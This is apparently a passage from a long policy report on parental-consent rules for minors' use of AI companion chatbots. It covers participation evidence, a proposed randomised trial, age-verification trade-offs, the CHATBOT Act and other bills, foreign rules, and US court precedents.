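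Children also get round rules with their parents' help. In anecdotes about Australia's social media ban collected by LifeLab, a health education programme at the University of Southampton, young people described shared family accounts and parents supplying their own identity documents for a child. These anecdotes don't show how common this is. In the US, nearly half of children aged 9–12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Some of these children probably lied about their age, while others may have openly used a parent's account. Patton's argument applies only to the children who hid their use.

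### Consent forms that never come back

Schools and researchers have long asked parents for permission. Under *passive* (opt-out) consent, a child takes part unless a parent objects, while under *active* (opt-in) consent, the child takes part only if a parent agrees. A consent rule for AI companions would have to require active consent.

The change makes a large difference to participation. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026) cites two reviews that pooled earlier studies. The last row of the table covers a mental health screening programme described in *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification*.

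| Setting | Participation under passive consent | Participation under active consent |
|---|---|---|
| Youth research (11 studies) | 90–100% | 30–60% |
| School mental health screening (38 studies) | 90–96% | 55–58% |
| One school screening programme | 85% | 66% |

Koning and van der Rijst saw the same thing in a Dutch alcohol-prevention study that changed its consent procedure partway through. Of 691 pupils who had taken part under passive consent and could have continued, only 50.9% did so once parents had to agree. Since only about 5% of parents object when silence counts as agreement, most of the parents who didn't consent probably had no objection but forgot, didn't see the message or didn't think it was worth answering.

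An app would get replies from more parents than a school survey does. Children have little reason to press a parent to sign a form for a questionnaire about alcohol, but a 14-year-old who wants an AI companion will remind her mother until she answers. The comparison with surveys fits better for a teenager who is too embarrassed to ask twice. If his father never opens the email, the effect is the same as a refusal.

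Parents like being asked, even if many don't reply. In *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023) showed 156 parents short videos of research in classrooms. The parents generally considered active consent more appropriate than passive consent, but for secondary school pupils they found the two about equally appropriate for several types of study, such as questionnaires. This fits the idea that a notice might be enough for older teenagers.

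Patton is more concerned about which children are shut out than about how many. In the screening programme in the table, participation fell most among the pupils at greatest risk. Similarly, most earlier studies found that requiring active consent disproportionately excluded pupils who smoked, drank or had lower grades.

The Dutch study is an exception. The pupils it lost were more likely to be older and female, and somewhat more likely to have parents with relaxed rules about alcohol, but Koning and van der Rijst concluded that they weren't a typical high-risk group. Pupils aged 16 and over could refuse for themselves, and the researchers didn't separate these refusals from cases where parents didn't respond, so the study is weak evidence about what parents do.

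It is also unclear whether excluding the children at risk would be a bad result. A depressed pupil who misses a screening test misses a chance of help, but one who can't open a companion account might miss some comfort and would also avoid software that often handles a crisis badly. The majority could reasonably want the rule to keep her in particular out. But a parent who doesn't answer the consent request is also less likely to notice if she finds another app.

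### Girls who would avoid a clinic

The best-known evidence for Patton's view comes from sexual health care. In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections.

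That 59% is the sum of the 47% who would have stopped using every service and the 12% who would have dropped or delayed some, according to ACLU's *Preventing Teenagers from Getting Contraceptives Unless They Tell a Parent*, a paper by a civil liberties group that opposes such laws. So about half would have kept using at least some services. This agrees with Jones and Boonstra's review, in which 52–77% of girls in three surveys said they would continue to visit a clinic.

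In the Wisconsin survey, 17-year-olds were only slightly less likely to avoid services, at 56%. If older teenagers feel the same about AI companions, notifying parents would deter them nearly as much as it deters younger ones. The survey also found that 11% of respondents would have stopped or delayed tests for sexually transmitted infections, even though they were told that the clinic would inform parents only about contraceptives. A consent rule for companions could similarly deter some teenagers from using services it didn't cover, such as a text helpline, because they wrongly expected their parents to find out.

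The girls were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly, but there is also some evidence of what teenagers actually did. Connecticut stopped requiring parental consent for HIV tests in October 1992. Jones and Boonstra report that over the next year, tests among minors rose by 104%, while tests among 18- to 22-year-olds fell. The fall in the older group makes it less likely that a general rise in concern about HIV explains the change. When McHenry County in Illinois began requiring consent for contraceptives at its public clinic in 1998, births to women under 19 rose there over the next two years but fell in similar counties nearby. One county is a small sample, but the result is in the direction the girls' survey answers suggested.

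In a later national survey of 1,526 girls, reported by MDedge, about 1% said their only reaction to parental notification would be to stop having sex, the response its supporters hoped for. The survey also found that 18% would have sex with no contraception or with unreliable methods.

These studies are good evidence that some teenagers will give up something they want rather than let a parent know. They can't show that giving up an AI companion would harm them. Contraceptives and HIV tests have well-established benefits, so a girl who avoids the clinic is worse off, but the only randomised trial of a companion, in adults, found no overall benefit. The girls had also come to a clinic they knew was confidential, so they probably cared about privacy more than most teenagers do. A teenager who wants to chat with a fictional character may not mind asking a parent.

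The comparison would be close, however, if teenagers moved to a less safe substitute. A teenager who leaves Character.AI, which no longer offers open-ended chat to minors, for an app that doesn't check who is using it may be taking a greater risk to keep a secret, as a girl does when she swaps prescribed contraceptives for withdrawal.

### LGBTQ and isolated teenagers

Researchers who work with LGBTQ teenagers have often argued that asking parents for permission does more harm than good. *Engaging LGBTQ+ Youth in Human-Centered Design of a Digital Health Intervention*, a 2026 account of an advisory group that met on Discord, says that parental permission "does not consistently function as a protective mechanism" for these teenagers, because it may reveal their sexuality to parents who don't know. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*,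 a 2025 study of stress and suicidal thoughts that had to obtain permission for participants aged 13–17, warns that fear of exposure deters some teenagers from joining such research.

Both papers give reasons for a policy more than they measure harm. When a teenager asks a parent for permission to join a sexual health study, the study's title reveals that he is gay, whereas a request to use Replika doesn't. A parent might wonder why he wants the app, but millions of teenagers who aren't gay want the same apps.

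Many LGBTQ minors look for help when researchers don't ask their parents. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* describes a trial for LGBTQ visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US non-profit. An ethics board let participants aged 14–17 join without a parent's consent, and by April 2026 they made up 2,004 of the 3,878 participants, or 52%. It isn't known how many would have stayed away if they had needed that consent. But LGBTQ teenagers mention problems with parents among the most common barriers to mental health care, so the number could be considerable.

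Some young people already take such problems to chatbots. JCOTS cites a US survey by researchers from RAND and Harvard in which 13.1% of young people had used generative AI for mental health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 and over, so it must have been below 13.1% among minors. In the English survey by Okechukwu and colleagues, such use was concentrated among minority and more vulnerable students.

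Where people live can isolate them. ITIF reports that more than 122 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals, and suggests that chatbots could fill some of the gap if they were safe. A 16-year-old in a small town with no counsellor and no openly gay adults may have only an AI companion to talk to at midnight.

JCOTS describes one study in which young people rated ChatGPT's replies as more relevant and useful than those of health professionals, but these ratings don't show that the replies were safe. After OpenAI launched its teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than one in four conversations that called for it. Dedicated AI companions did far worse than general-purpose chatbots in the tests by Brewster and colleagues.

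An AI companion is also less private than it feels. JCOTS cites research showing that companion chatbots routinely contradict their own privacy policies and many companion apps collect extensive personal data. A boy who hasn't told his parents he thinks he is gay may reveal it to the company by telling a character.

Patton is right that needing a parent's permission would be a real obstacle for these teenagers, but a companion seems a poor choice for the private first step he wants to protect. A general-purpose chatbot, which the Council's rule would probably leave open to them, is usually a better choice, and a moderated LGBTQ support service run by people would be better still. The permission requirement would do much more harm if a website that offers support to teenagers had to treat its own chatbot as a companion.

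### Homes where a parent can't or won't help

The case for consent assumes a parent who is present, has time and wants the best for the child. Research ethics boards know that this isn't always true. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* reports experts' views on when a study might go ahead without a parent's consent. The cases they gave included parents who are unavailable or not competent to consent, "antisocial/problematic parents", and research about a young person's relationship with their parents. A board can consider such facts for one study at a time, but a companion company that signs up thousands of teenagers a day can't find out what their homes are like.

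A mother who works nights and looks after three children may approve the app without reading anything, or never see the request. Her son's access depends on her workload, and she is unlikely to review the decision in six months. Default safeguards would protect him more than her consent would. England's Children's Commissioner, in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), goes further and wants to close services with risky features to everyone under 18 until companies fix those features. That would protect him as much as it would protect a child with attentive parents, though it would also overrule those parents.

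Abuse is a harder case. Suppose a 14-year-old's father hits her. She would need his consent to use a companion, and he might refuse because he doesn't want her to confide in anyone. If he consented, a tool that reported the subjects of her chats to him could put her in danger. JCOTS notes that Meta has announced settings that show parents the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI characters.

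The girl would probably lose little practical protection if she couldn't use a companion, since so few of them refer a teenager in trouble to a specific service. But she needs a way to reach help without asking her father. A law could require the locked sign-up page to show a child abuse helpline and a crisis line to anyone who opens it, without requiring an account or notifying a parent. This would cost companies almost nothing, and neither side of the Council's vote has an obvious reason to object.

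### What a fair trial would measure

Companies may already have the policies needed for an experiment. ITIF says that Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, while JCOTS describes a setting that lets parents turn the characters off. A teenager whose parents do nothing has no access under the first policy and full access under the second. Comparing the two would show how much of the effect of consent comes from parents' decisions and how much from their doing nothing.

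Researchers could recruit teenagers who want an AI companion but don't yet have one, and randomly assign their families to one of three groups. In the first, a parent would have to agree before the account opened. In the second, the company would only notify a parent. In the third, the company would not contact a parent at all. All three groups would have the same default safeguards, so that the trial tested only the parents' role.

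The researchers would have to follow every teenager they assigned, including those whose parents refused or never replied. Otherwise they could count teenagers who got around the rule as non-users. If a girl's parents refuse and she opens an account with another company by claiming to be 25, the first company's records show one fewer teenage user. The researchers would therefore need to measure use of any companion or chatbot, ideally from the phone with the teenager's agreement, since teenagers who are hiding their use may not report it.

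Some of the outcomes would test the Council members' claims directly:

- whether a parent could name the companion and say roughly what the teenager used it for, checked against the teenager's own answer
- whether they had talked about it, and whether the teenager found the conversation helpful
- whether the teenager had used a false age, a borrowed account or a different app
- whether a teenager who had a bad experience told any adult

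The trial should also record sleep, loneliness, distress, time with friends and exposure to sexual content, because informing parents is of little use if their children are no better off. A year would be a sensible minimum, since a three-week trial might cover the conversation at sign-up but end before the child forms a habit.

Such a trial wouldn't need to be enormous to answer Hale's question. Suppose that half the families without a consent rule talk about the app, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

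$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.5(1-0.5)+0.6(1-0.6)\right]}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384$$

families. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To answer the same question for LGBTQ teenagers alone, if they were a tenth of the sample, each group would need about 3,840 families. A trial that reported only the average could easily find that consent helped most families and miss the harm to the teenagers Patton had in mind.

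Recruitment would be the most awkward part. If joining required a parent's signature, the trial would lose the families who don't return forms, and every remaining parent would already know about the companion. An ethics board could let older teenagers join on their own, as the Mental Health America trial did. But the researchers would have to warn them that the company might contact their parents, and those with the most to fear would decline. *The Use of Waivers of Guardian Permission in the United States*, a 2026 review of digital health studies, found that studies requiring a guardian's permission kept more of their participants to the end, and attributed this mainly to meeting them in person. So the researchers would need to keep in equally close contact with all three groups.

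Researchers could also anonymously ask the teenagers who declined to join the trial what they would do under a consent rule, much as Reddy and colleagues asked girls in Wisconsin, and compare their answers with the trial's results. If consent led to more conversations and little hidden use in the trial, but most of the teenagers who declined said they would lie about their age, a legislature would know which teenagers the rule was failing.

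## What a consent rule must settle, and the laws that have tried

The Council voted on an eleven-word question. A legislature that agreed with the majority would still have to decide which products need consent, how a company finds out that a user is a minor, who counts as a parent, and what the parent agrees to. The CHATBOT Act, the Senate bill that would require consent for teenagers, covers most of these points, though some of its provisions would have odd results.

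### Which products need consent

A rule covering only dedicated companion apps would miss the many children who confide in general-purpose chatbots. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 British users aged 13–18 that covered ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It found that 96% had used at least one of 31 listed apps as a companion. *UK National Survey on Teen AI Companion User Attitudes* reports that the researchers surveyed only teenagers who already used an AI companion, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how common companions are.

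The survey is more useful on how these teenagers regard AI companions. About half (52%) had confided in one about something important at least once, and 53% had moderate to complete trust in the companions' advice. Most (56%) believed such systems can think or understand, but 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. Only 7% thought AI was replacing some of their friendships, while 26% thought it was helping them make more. These are the teenagers' own impressions, but they suggest that a chatbot's role in a teenager's life depends on more than its marketing.

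A wider definition would cover teenagers who confide in ChatGPT, but also those who use it for chemistry. The version of the CHATBOT Act that went to the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2026 uses such a definition, covering any website or app whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot capable of open-ended conversation. It excludes software limited to a narrow purpose, such as customer service, and products that mainly teach. A 16-year-old could therefore use an algebra tutoring app without a parent's consent, but would need that consent to open a ChatGPT account for help with the same algebra.

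The definition also has gaps in its coverage of companions. Instagram's primary function isn't to provide a chatbot, so Meta could argue that the AI characters inside it fall outside the bill. And because a company needs consent only before a teenager creates an account, a chatbot that doesn't require an account could still serve teenagers without consent.

Other lawmakers have also struggled to decide which chatbots to cover. The GUARD Act's age checks originally applied to general models, but senators narrowed them to companions, according to Roll Call. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile it, note that definitions of "chatbot" differ widely. A company may need a parent's permission in one state for a product that another state's law doesn't cover.

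Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring consent for particular features in any chatbot. ChatGPT could answer chemistry questions for everyone, but it would need a parent's approval to remember a child's past conversations or play the role of a boyfriend. The drafters would have to define each feature, which is easy for memory but harder for a persona.

### How a company finds out who is a minor

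A company can ask for a parent's consent only if it realises the user is a minor, so a consent law must specify how much the company has to do to find out. The US children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to general services only when they actually know a user is under 13, which gives companies a reason not to find out. California's Adam's Law removes that reason by requiring companies to treat users of unknown age as minors.

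The CHATBOT Act falls between the two: a company "knows" a user's age if it has actual knowledge or if the circumstances fairly imply it. This could be a demanding standard for chatbots because conversations contain so much evidence of age. A user who enters a birth year of 1999 but spends three weeks discussing her ninth-grade teachers has revealed her approximate age. But to use that evidence, the company would have to scan private conversations, including those of adults.

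The bill states that it doesn't require age verification or the collection of new data about age. Reason Foundation still calls age verification a precondition for access under the bill, because the vague standard encourages companies to collect more data. Both descriptions are partly true, since a company that isn't required to check ages might still check everyone's to avoid being sued over what it should have noticed. The bill does forbid companies to use such data for anything else or keep it longer than necessary.

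The methods of checking age fail in different ways. A typed birth date is free to collect but stops almost nobody who is willing to lie. Identity documents are much more accurate, but a child can borrow an older sibling's, and a company that stores them becomes a target for thieves. Face estimation needs no document, but it is least accurate near the age limit.

A simple calculation shows why. Assume, for illustration, that a program's estimates are unbiased and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The chance that a person of age $a$ appears older than a threshold $t$ is

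$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-a}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With the threshold at 18, about 31% of people who have just turned 17 would pass as adults, but only 2% of those who have just turned 14. Raising the threshold to 21 would cut the first figure to about 2%. But about 69% of 20-year-olds would then fail and have to prove their age in some other way. So the minors who slip through would mostly be 17, the age at which the case for consent is weakest, and the cost of stopping them would fall on young adults.

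A phone or app store can also supply the age. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, developers must request a user's age bracket when someone downloads and launches an app, according to the non-profit newsroom CalMatters. The developer then learns that a user is, for example, 13–15 without seeing a birth certificate or a face. The age bracket's accuracy depends on what someone entered when setting up the phone, and it may be wrong if a child uses a parent's tablet.

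*Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, describes AI chatbots as a new frontier for age verification, which has already spread through state laws on social media and app stores. New York's chatbot law has some sensible privacy terms that a consent rule could copy. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer several methods of verifying age, at least one of which doesn't rely on a government document, and must delete the age data after the check.

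### Who counts as the parent

COPPA has the longest record of any law on checking parents online. Since 2000 it has required services aimed at children under 13, and services that know a user is under 13, to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. The parent can later review the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, accepts several methods of parental consent. A parent can sign and return a form, make a card payment that notifies the account holder, speak to trained staff by phone or video, show an identity document, or answer questions that a child would be unlikely to get right. A company that doesn't disclose the child's information to others may use a simpler method, such as an email to the parent followed by a second confirmation.

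These methods are better at showing that an adult agreed than that the adult is the child's parent. A 19-year-old brother with a debit card could approve a companion for his 13-year-old sister. A company could ask for a birth certificate to prove parenthood, but it would then hold sensitive papers on millions of families, and some parents, such as recent immigrants, might struggle to produce one. The CHATBOT Act adopts COPPA's standard and doesn't require a government document to prove the relationship. That is probably the right compromise, though the word "verifiable" overstates what these checks can establish.

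COPPA's methods also don't account for parents who disagree. Suppose a 14-year-old's parents are divorced. Her mother refuses to let her use a companion, so she asks her father, who agrees. The CHATBOT Act requires consent from "the parent", which includes legal guardians, and has no provision for disagreement, so the account would open. Her mother couldn't close it either, because under the bill only a parent who gave consent can withdraw it.

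A legislature could instead let any parent with legal responsibility withdraw consent. This would protect a child whose more careful parent found out later, but would also give quarrelling parents another thing to fight about, and the company could not judge who was right. A reasonable compromise would be to accept one parent's consent, let either parent close the account, and leave lasting disputes to the family courts, which already decide on schools and medical treatment.

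The bill also defines a teenager only by age, with no exception for a 17-year-old whom a court has declared independent of his parents. It gives teenagers no way to challenge a parent's refusal. An appeal would be excessive for a piece of software, but an exception for legally independent minors would need only one sentence in the bill.

### What the parent agrees to

Consent to access is the simplest version, and the one the Council's question suggests. Once a parent agrees, the child can use everything the product offers to minors.

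Consent to data, as under COPPA, covers what information a company may collect from a child and how the company may use it. Amendments that the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2025 require separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission said that disclosure for training AI isn't integral, so a parent can allow the chats without letting the company share them for that purpose. But a data rule doesn't restrict how a character treats the child, including whether it flatters her or begs her to stay.

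Some lawmakers have begun to require consent for certain features. Under AB 2023, the Assembly's twin of Adam's Law, only a parent could turn on a chatbot's lasting memory, by giving "affirmative consent", according to a California Legislature analysis. Another Legislature analysis of the bill describes parental controls that would let parents disable access for children under 16. A younger teenager could then start using a companion without asking, and a parent could stop her later.

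The Youth AI Privacy Act, a separate bill in Congress, also restricts memory. It would let a chatbot use a minor's personal data for only 30 days unless a parent extended the period through verifiable consent (Casper, 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*). Senator Ed Markey, the bill's sponsor, defended the limit as a guard against "effectively having a permanent memory for minors". This is a good use of consent, because memory benefits some families and a parent can understand the request. A request to approve "emotional engagement features" would be much harder for her to judge.

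Parents also need a way to change their minds. When a parent withdraws consent under the CHATBOT Act, the company must suspend, delete or otherwise disable the account. The bill doesn't specify what happens to the stored conversations. A parent could withdraw consent after an argument about a school report, and within minutes a teenager could lose a character he has talked to every night for a year, while the company kept the transcripts. A better rule would give him a short period to save a copy of the data before the company deletes it, and would show him where to find human support.

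### One thousand teenagers under two versions of the rule

The number of teenagers a consent rule reaches depends on which chatbots it covers. In Pew's 2025 survey of US teenagers aged 13–17, 9% used Character.AI and 64% used some AI chatbot. Out of every 1,000 teenagers, a rule for dedicated apps would therefore reach at least 90, and a rule for all chatbots would reach about 640. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors, so here it stands in for whichever apps they use instead.

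Several of the later steps have no good figures, so the assumptions in the table are guesses, except for the share of parents who answer. That share comes from the upper end of participation rates in youth research that required active consent. For the parents' decisions, the table uses Pew's finding that 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and about 80% with their teenager using one to look up information.

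| Step | Rate | Basis | Companion apps only | All chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager uses a covered product | 9% or 64% | Pew | 90 | 640 |
| Company recognises a minor | 80% | Assumption | 72 | 512 |
| Parent answers the request | 60% | Assumption based on consent forms | 43 | 307 |
| Parent agrees | 18% or 80% | Pew, on parents' comfort | 8 | 246 |
| Parent completes the verification | 90% | Assumption | 7 | 221 |

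Under the narrow rule, 7 of the 90 teenagers would have an account with a parent's consent, 18 would pass as adults, and 65 would be locked out. Of those 65, about 35 would have parents who refused and 29 parents who never answered. If a quarter of the 65 moved to an app that accepted a false birth date, another 16 would be using a companion without permission.

Both sides of the Council's vote could cite this result. The number using a companion without a parent's consent would fall from 90 to 34. But those 34 would still outnumber the 7 approved users, and companies would treat the 34 as adults.

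Better age checks would change the balance more than better verification of parents. If companies recognised 95% of minors, about 5 of the 90 would pass as adults. If every willing parent completed the verification, approved accounts would rise only from 7 to 8. Parents' attitudes affect the number of approved accounts more than either kind of check. If half the parents who answered said yes, about 19 accounts would open.

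The wide rule would block 291 teenagers from chatbots that many of them use for homework. The number of approved accounts also depends heavily on what parents think the product is for. If they thought of emotional support when they read the request, and only 18% agreed, approvals would drop from 221 to about 50. Companies would therefore have an incentive to present the chatbot as a homework tool on the consent form, so a law would need to control what the form tells parents.

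### The CHATBOT Act's family accounts

The CHATBOT Act's family accounts would let parents see their child's conversations, set time limits, turn off rewards and notifications, and limit the chatbot's memory. Children under 13 would have to use a family account, but a teenager's parent could consent to the chatbot without one.

Until a parent opened a family account, the company would have to lock the teenager's time limits, notifications and similar settings at the most protective level. A father who trusts his 17-year-old and wants her to have ordinary settings would therefore have to open an account that gives him access to all her chats. He wouldn't have to read them, but she would know that he could. The bill could avoid this by letting parents change settings without getting access to the chats, which would also answer part of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's privacy objection.

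The phrase "most protective" is also a problem because, read literally, the most protective time limit is zero minutes. Congress presumably intended the account to be usable once a parent consents, but the text doesn't specify a limit, so the Federal Trade Commission or a court would have to work out a sensible one.

The rules would take effect a year after enactment. Companies would have to close existing accounts that they knew belonged to minors who lacked the required consent or family account. Those users or their parents would have 90 days to ask for a copy of their data. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law. States could still set stricter protections for children.

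Within two years of the law taking effect, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would have to tell Congress how many parents had adopted family accounts and how effective each control was. A separate study would examine chatbots' effects on minors' relationships. Researchers would have two years to do the study but only one year to report its findings.

The committee replaced the bill's original text before approving it on 5 August 2026. According to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the amended bill keeps the family accounts, teenage consent and protective defaults. It also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to prevent obscene material and assistance with suicide. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor had a family account, notify the parents. That makes the bill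 stronger than a consent requirement alone, though a suicidal teenager whose parents had declined the family account would get only the referral. The bill then went to the full Senate and, like the GUARD Act, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

### Consent in state law

No state appears to require a parent's consent specifically before a minor uses an AI companion. According to *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a page by the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for age-check companies, none had passed such a rule by 20 February 2026, three days after the Council published its vote. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the US consumer group Public Citizen, lists twelve bills that would have restricted manipulative features but let parents override the restriction. By late June, eleven had failed and sponsors had withdrawn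 the twelfth.

More than half of all the bills on the tracker had failed by then, so this is only weak evidence that legislators dislike consent. But the laws that passed mostly put duties on companies. New York went further in its budget, which Public Citizen describes as banning companions for minors on social media platforms.

Teenagers may still end up needing parental consent for AI companions under laws written for apps in general. App store accountability acts require a store to check a user's age category and obtain verifiable parental consent before a minor downloads any app. Four states had passed one by June 2026, but none was yet in effect, according to *Children's Online Privacy* (2026) by the US law firm Loeb & Loeb. Such a law would require consent for a torch app as well as for Replika or ChatGPT, so parents might approve requests without much thought. It would also not cover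 companions that run in a web browser.

A companion law should copy one feature of these acts. A developer must tell the store about significant changes to an app, and the store must then obtain the parent's consent again. If a parent approved a homework app in January and it added romantic characters in March, the store would have to ask the parent again. This requirement would cover changes to the app, but not changes in how a child uses it.

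Many of the newer social media laws also require a parent's consent for a teenager's account, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026*. A parent who consents to an Instagram account under one of these laws might unknowingly also be consenting to any AI characters inside it.

### Consent rules abroad

Italy's rule is broader than any in US state law. Its AI law, Law 132 of 2025, came into force in October 2025 and requires consent from whoever has parental responsibility before a child under 14 uses AI. Young people aged 14–17 can consent for themselves to the use of their personal data, provided that the information they receive is easy to find and understand. Because the law covers AI in general, it does not need to define a companion, but it also requires parental consent for a 12-year-old to use translation software.

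Under existing privacy law, Italy's data protection authority blocked the AI companion Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023. It later fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly because the company had no effective age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. The case suggests that a regulator's willingness to enforce existing law can matter as much as a new consent clause.

China's internet regulator proposed a rule much closer to the Council's in December 2025. Its draft on human-like AI services would require a guardian's explicit consent before a company provided emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians could also see summaries of the child's use, block particular characters, limit time and prevent payments. If a company suspected that a user was a minor, it would have to switch the account to a protected mode and let the user appeal. The draft requires consent for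 emotional companionship, the use that causes concern, whatever the app is called, but a company would have to decide when ordinary help becomes companionship.

The European Parliament's non-binding resolution, which would let parents approve access from 13, left the details of verification to later legislation.

| Measure | Products | Who needs a parent's consent | What the consent covers | Status |
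|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Online services for children, or that know a user is a child | Under 13 | Collection and use of personal data | In force since 2000 |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Services that mainly provide a chatbot | Under 18, with a family account below 13 | The account | Approved in committee, August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | AI chatbots | Minors | Use of data beyond 30 days | Approved in committee, August 2026 |
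| App store acts | All apps in a store | Minors | Each download or purchase | Passed in four states by June 2026 |
| Italy's Law 132 | AI in general | Under 14 | Access and personal data | In force since October 2025 |
| China's draft | Human-like AI services | Minors | Emotional companionship | Draft of December 2025 |
| European Parliament resolution | Social media, video platforms and AI companions | Ages 13–15 | Access | Non-binding |

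### How US courts have treated parental consent

An American consent law would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. The most important precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Because parents could still buy the games for their children, the state argued that the ban helped parents. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that such laws impose "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto".

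The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest means available. California's law failed partly because the state's studies showed correlations but did not show that the games harmed children. Scalia also found it strange that the state would call the games dangerous yet let any child have them if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved.

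Both points are awkward for the Council's majority. Marc Potenza makes a precautionary argument that lawmakers should act before anyone has proved the harm, but under strict scrutiny the state must prove it first. And a state that described companions as a threat to children's lives would have to explain why parental consent made them acceptable. It could answer that the danger varies from child to child and that parents know which children are vulnerable. The evidence on unwanted sexual content and bad crisis advice would also help the state, since it concerns what the products do.

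Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his dissent in *Brown* that the First Amendment, as originally understood, gives no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. A court that adopted his view would easily uphold a consent rule.

Lower courts mostly followed the majority when states began to require consent for social media accounts. A federal judge blocked Arkansas's law, which applied to everyone under 18, in 2023 and permanently struck it down in 2025. He objected to the burden on both minors and adults and found the law too vague. Whether it covered a company depended on the company's "primary purpose", and at the hearing the state's expert and its lawyer disagreed about whether that included Snapchat. The phrase "primary function" in the CHATBOT Act could make it similarly unclear whether that law covers Instagram.

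Recent appeals have gone better for the states. A judge blocked Ohio's consent law in 2024, but Inside Privacy reports that a federal appeals court has since lifted the block. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that the companies' trade group hadn't shown enough reason to block it immediately. Neither decision settled whether consent requirements are lawful.

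Critics also complain that app store laws apply to almost every app. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Texas law shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter or buy a book.

States have had more success with age checks for pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law by applying a more lenient test, because the state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and the check burdened adults only incidentally. A state could use that reasoning to defend age checks for sexual role-play. The same reasoning would be much less useful for defending age checks on a companion that talks about football and loneliness, because minors normally have a right to hear about those subjects.

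The judge in the Setzer case declined, at an early stage, to assume that a chatbot's replies are speech at all. If higher courts decide that they aren't, a state will find a consent rule much easier to defend. Otherwise, much will depend on how the law is drafted. A law that covers all chatbots restricts access to information on every subject, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has raised constitutional concerns about the CHATBOT Act and other bills, according to Casper. A law that requires consent only for memory or manipulative features restricts much less of what a teenager may read, and a state could defend it as regulation of a product's design. To defend a rule about personal data, a state could point to COPPA's long record, but COPPA covers only children under 13, and no one knows whether courts would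 accept the same rule for a 17-year-old.
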